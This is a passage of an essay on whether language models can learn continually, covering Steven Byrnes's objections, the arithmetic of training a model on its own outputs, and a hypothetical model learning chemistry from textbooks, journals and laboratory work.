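Steven Byrnes, a physicist who researches AI safety at the Astera Institute, thinks this difference is fundamental. For him, the important ability is figuring things out and then building on the result, as people did when they invented mathematics and science without teachers. He doubts that today's language models could do that. He allows that one might invent a new mathematical concept if it already had everything that led up to it, but he doubts that the model could spend months developing the concept further while all its new knowledge was in the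 prompt.

In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026), Byrnes argues that a model can't acquire continual learning by imitating people. An expert's behaviour after a year of study depends on how the year changed her brain. A network with fixed weights would have to reproduce the effect of those changes from its prompt alone, and he thinks no such network can come close, however long the prompt is. If developers instead wrote a program that kept collecting data and retraining the model, he would credit the learning to that program, not to imitation.

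That concession matters because AI companies already add knowledge to their models by retraining them. One reply to Byrnes is that human progress also depends on each generation teaching the next. A million copies of one model could each gather a week of experience, and developers could train its successor on the best of that experience. Byrnes expects errors to build up in this process, since the model would learn its own mistakes and then reason from them.

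There is some mathematics behind his worry. Suppose that a model produces each text *x* with probability *p*(*x*), and developers train it on a very large sample of its own texts. Training moves the model's settings θ in the direction that makes the sampled texts more probable. On average, that direction is

$$\sum_x p_\theta(x)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x) = \sum_x \nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

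A model learns nothing by copying its own answers. The probabilities of those answers always add up to 1, so they cannot all rise at once, and the average change is zero. If the sampling favours likely answers, copying can make the model worse. For example, a model might give a wrong answer with probability 0.6 and the right one with probability 0.4. If each round of sampling squares these probabilities and rescales them before the model learns from the result, the probability of the wrong answer rises to 0.69, then 0.84, then 0.96.

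The fix is to train only on answers that have passed an outside check, such as an experiment, a proof checker or a textbook's answer key. Someone learning an established science has plenty of these checks. Byrnes's objection is therefore weaker for a model learning what people already know than for one that has to create a science from nothing.

A model may need many more worked problems than a student does to become fluent in chemistry, though it can also read many more. Similarly, self-driving systems need enormous amounts of driving data, while a teenager can learn to drive in a few dozen hours. Critics object that the teenager has had nearly two decades of general experience first. Byrnes agrees that this makes the raw comparison unfair, but points out that no existing algorithm could become a competent driver from 18 years of varied experience followed by 30 hours of lessons.

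In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel quotes a further test of general ability from Byrnes. Skilled and enterprising immigrants fit into a new economy almost at once, and Byrnes argues that a true AGI should do the same. Patel concluded that businesses had been slow to adopt AI outside programming mainly because the models lacked necessary abilities. The comparison is less helpful for a science the reasoner doesn't know, because an experienced engineer who moves abroad has to learn a new workplace but already knows engineering.

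### A model without chemistry

A hypothetical model is about as capable as the best current ones, but its developers kept all chemistry out of its training. It is competent in mathematics, atomic physics and programming, and must now learn to do chemistry. It receives textbooks first, then journals, and finally a laboratory.

A large introductory textbook might have 1,000 pages and 600,000 words. At 250 words a minute, a person would need 40 hours to read it, and a model that reads 100 times as fast would need 24 minutes. After reading it, the model should know the ratio it needs for the potassium chlorate problem, and it can already do the arithmetic. Its knowledge of physics should help it understand why some bonds are stronger than others. It could practise on the exercises and check its answers.

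An afternoon with chemistry textbooks may well be enough to close the gap for examination questions. The textbooks also explain much of how chemistry is organised, such as the grouping of compounds by how they react. But they leave out most of the conditions under which the reactions they describe fail. They contain few recent results and hardly any of the specialised facts that a research problem might require. As in the toy model of knowledge, a task that needs ten such facts could easily fail if one is missing.

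Reading scientific journals would fill many of these gaps. If the model received 5 million papers of 5,000 words each, or 25 billion words in all, a single copy reading 25,000 words a minute would take nearly two years. A thousand copies could finish in about 17 hours, but each would have read only a thousandth of the literature, and they could miss a connection between two papers that different copies had read. Further training could put the knowledge from all the papers into one model. The papers come to about 33 billion tokens, far fewer than the 550 billion that O'Brien and his colleagues used to train a weak model, though the developers would have to mix in other text to preserve the model's other abilities.

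The model would learn detailed procedures from the journals, and it could notice where results conflict. It might draw conclusions that chemists had missed, as AlphaFold did with protein structures. But it couldn't learn what chemists left out of the journals, such as most of their failed reactions and the know-how they never put into words.

A general reasoner that learned a science from its papers would also absorb their errors. In 2003, chemists reported that they could join two ring-shaped molecules without the palladium catalyst that the reaction normally needs. Two years later, members of the same group traced the result to about 50 parts per billion of palladium in the sodium carbonate they had used. A model that had read the first paper but not the second might have suspected contamination, because the reaction normally needs palladium, but it would have needed a sample to test to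 find the palladium.

A general reasoner with a laboratory could run that test. It could also repeat published procedures and record which ones fail, information that the journals lack. Trying the same reaction with purer ingredients, a drier flask or slower stirring would show which details matter, including some that the original chemists never noticed. The people who built the first TEA laser also learned by trial and error, without a teacher.

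The model still needs people or robots to do the laboratory work. If it directs human technicians, their skill limits what it can do, and they may not report a faint smell or an odd colour that an experienced chemist would take as a warning. If it controls robots, it can repeat a procedure exactly, but only with the substances and movements that the robots can manage. Good sensors would help with both problems if the model can interpret their data, but leading models are still weak at reading spectra and images.

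The model must also wait for laboratory experiments to finish. If a reaction runs overnight, the result arrives in the morning, however fast the model reasons. It can run hundreds of reactions at once when they don't depend on one another, and it can reduce the number it needs by choosing them well. But to find out whether a new coating will survive ten winters outdoors, it must either wait ten years or heat the coating in an oven and rely on a theory about how heat speeds up decay.
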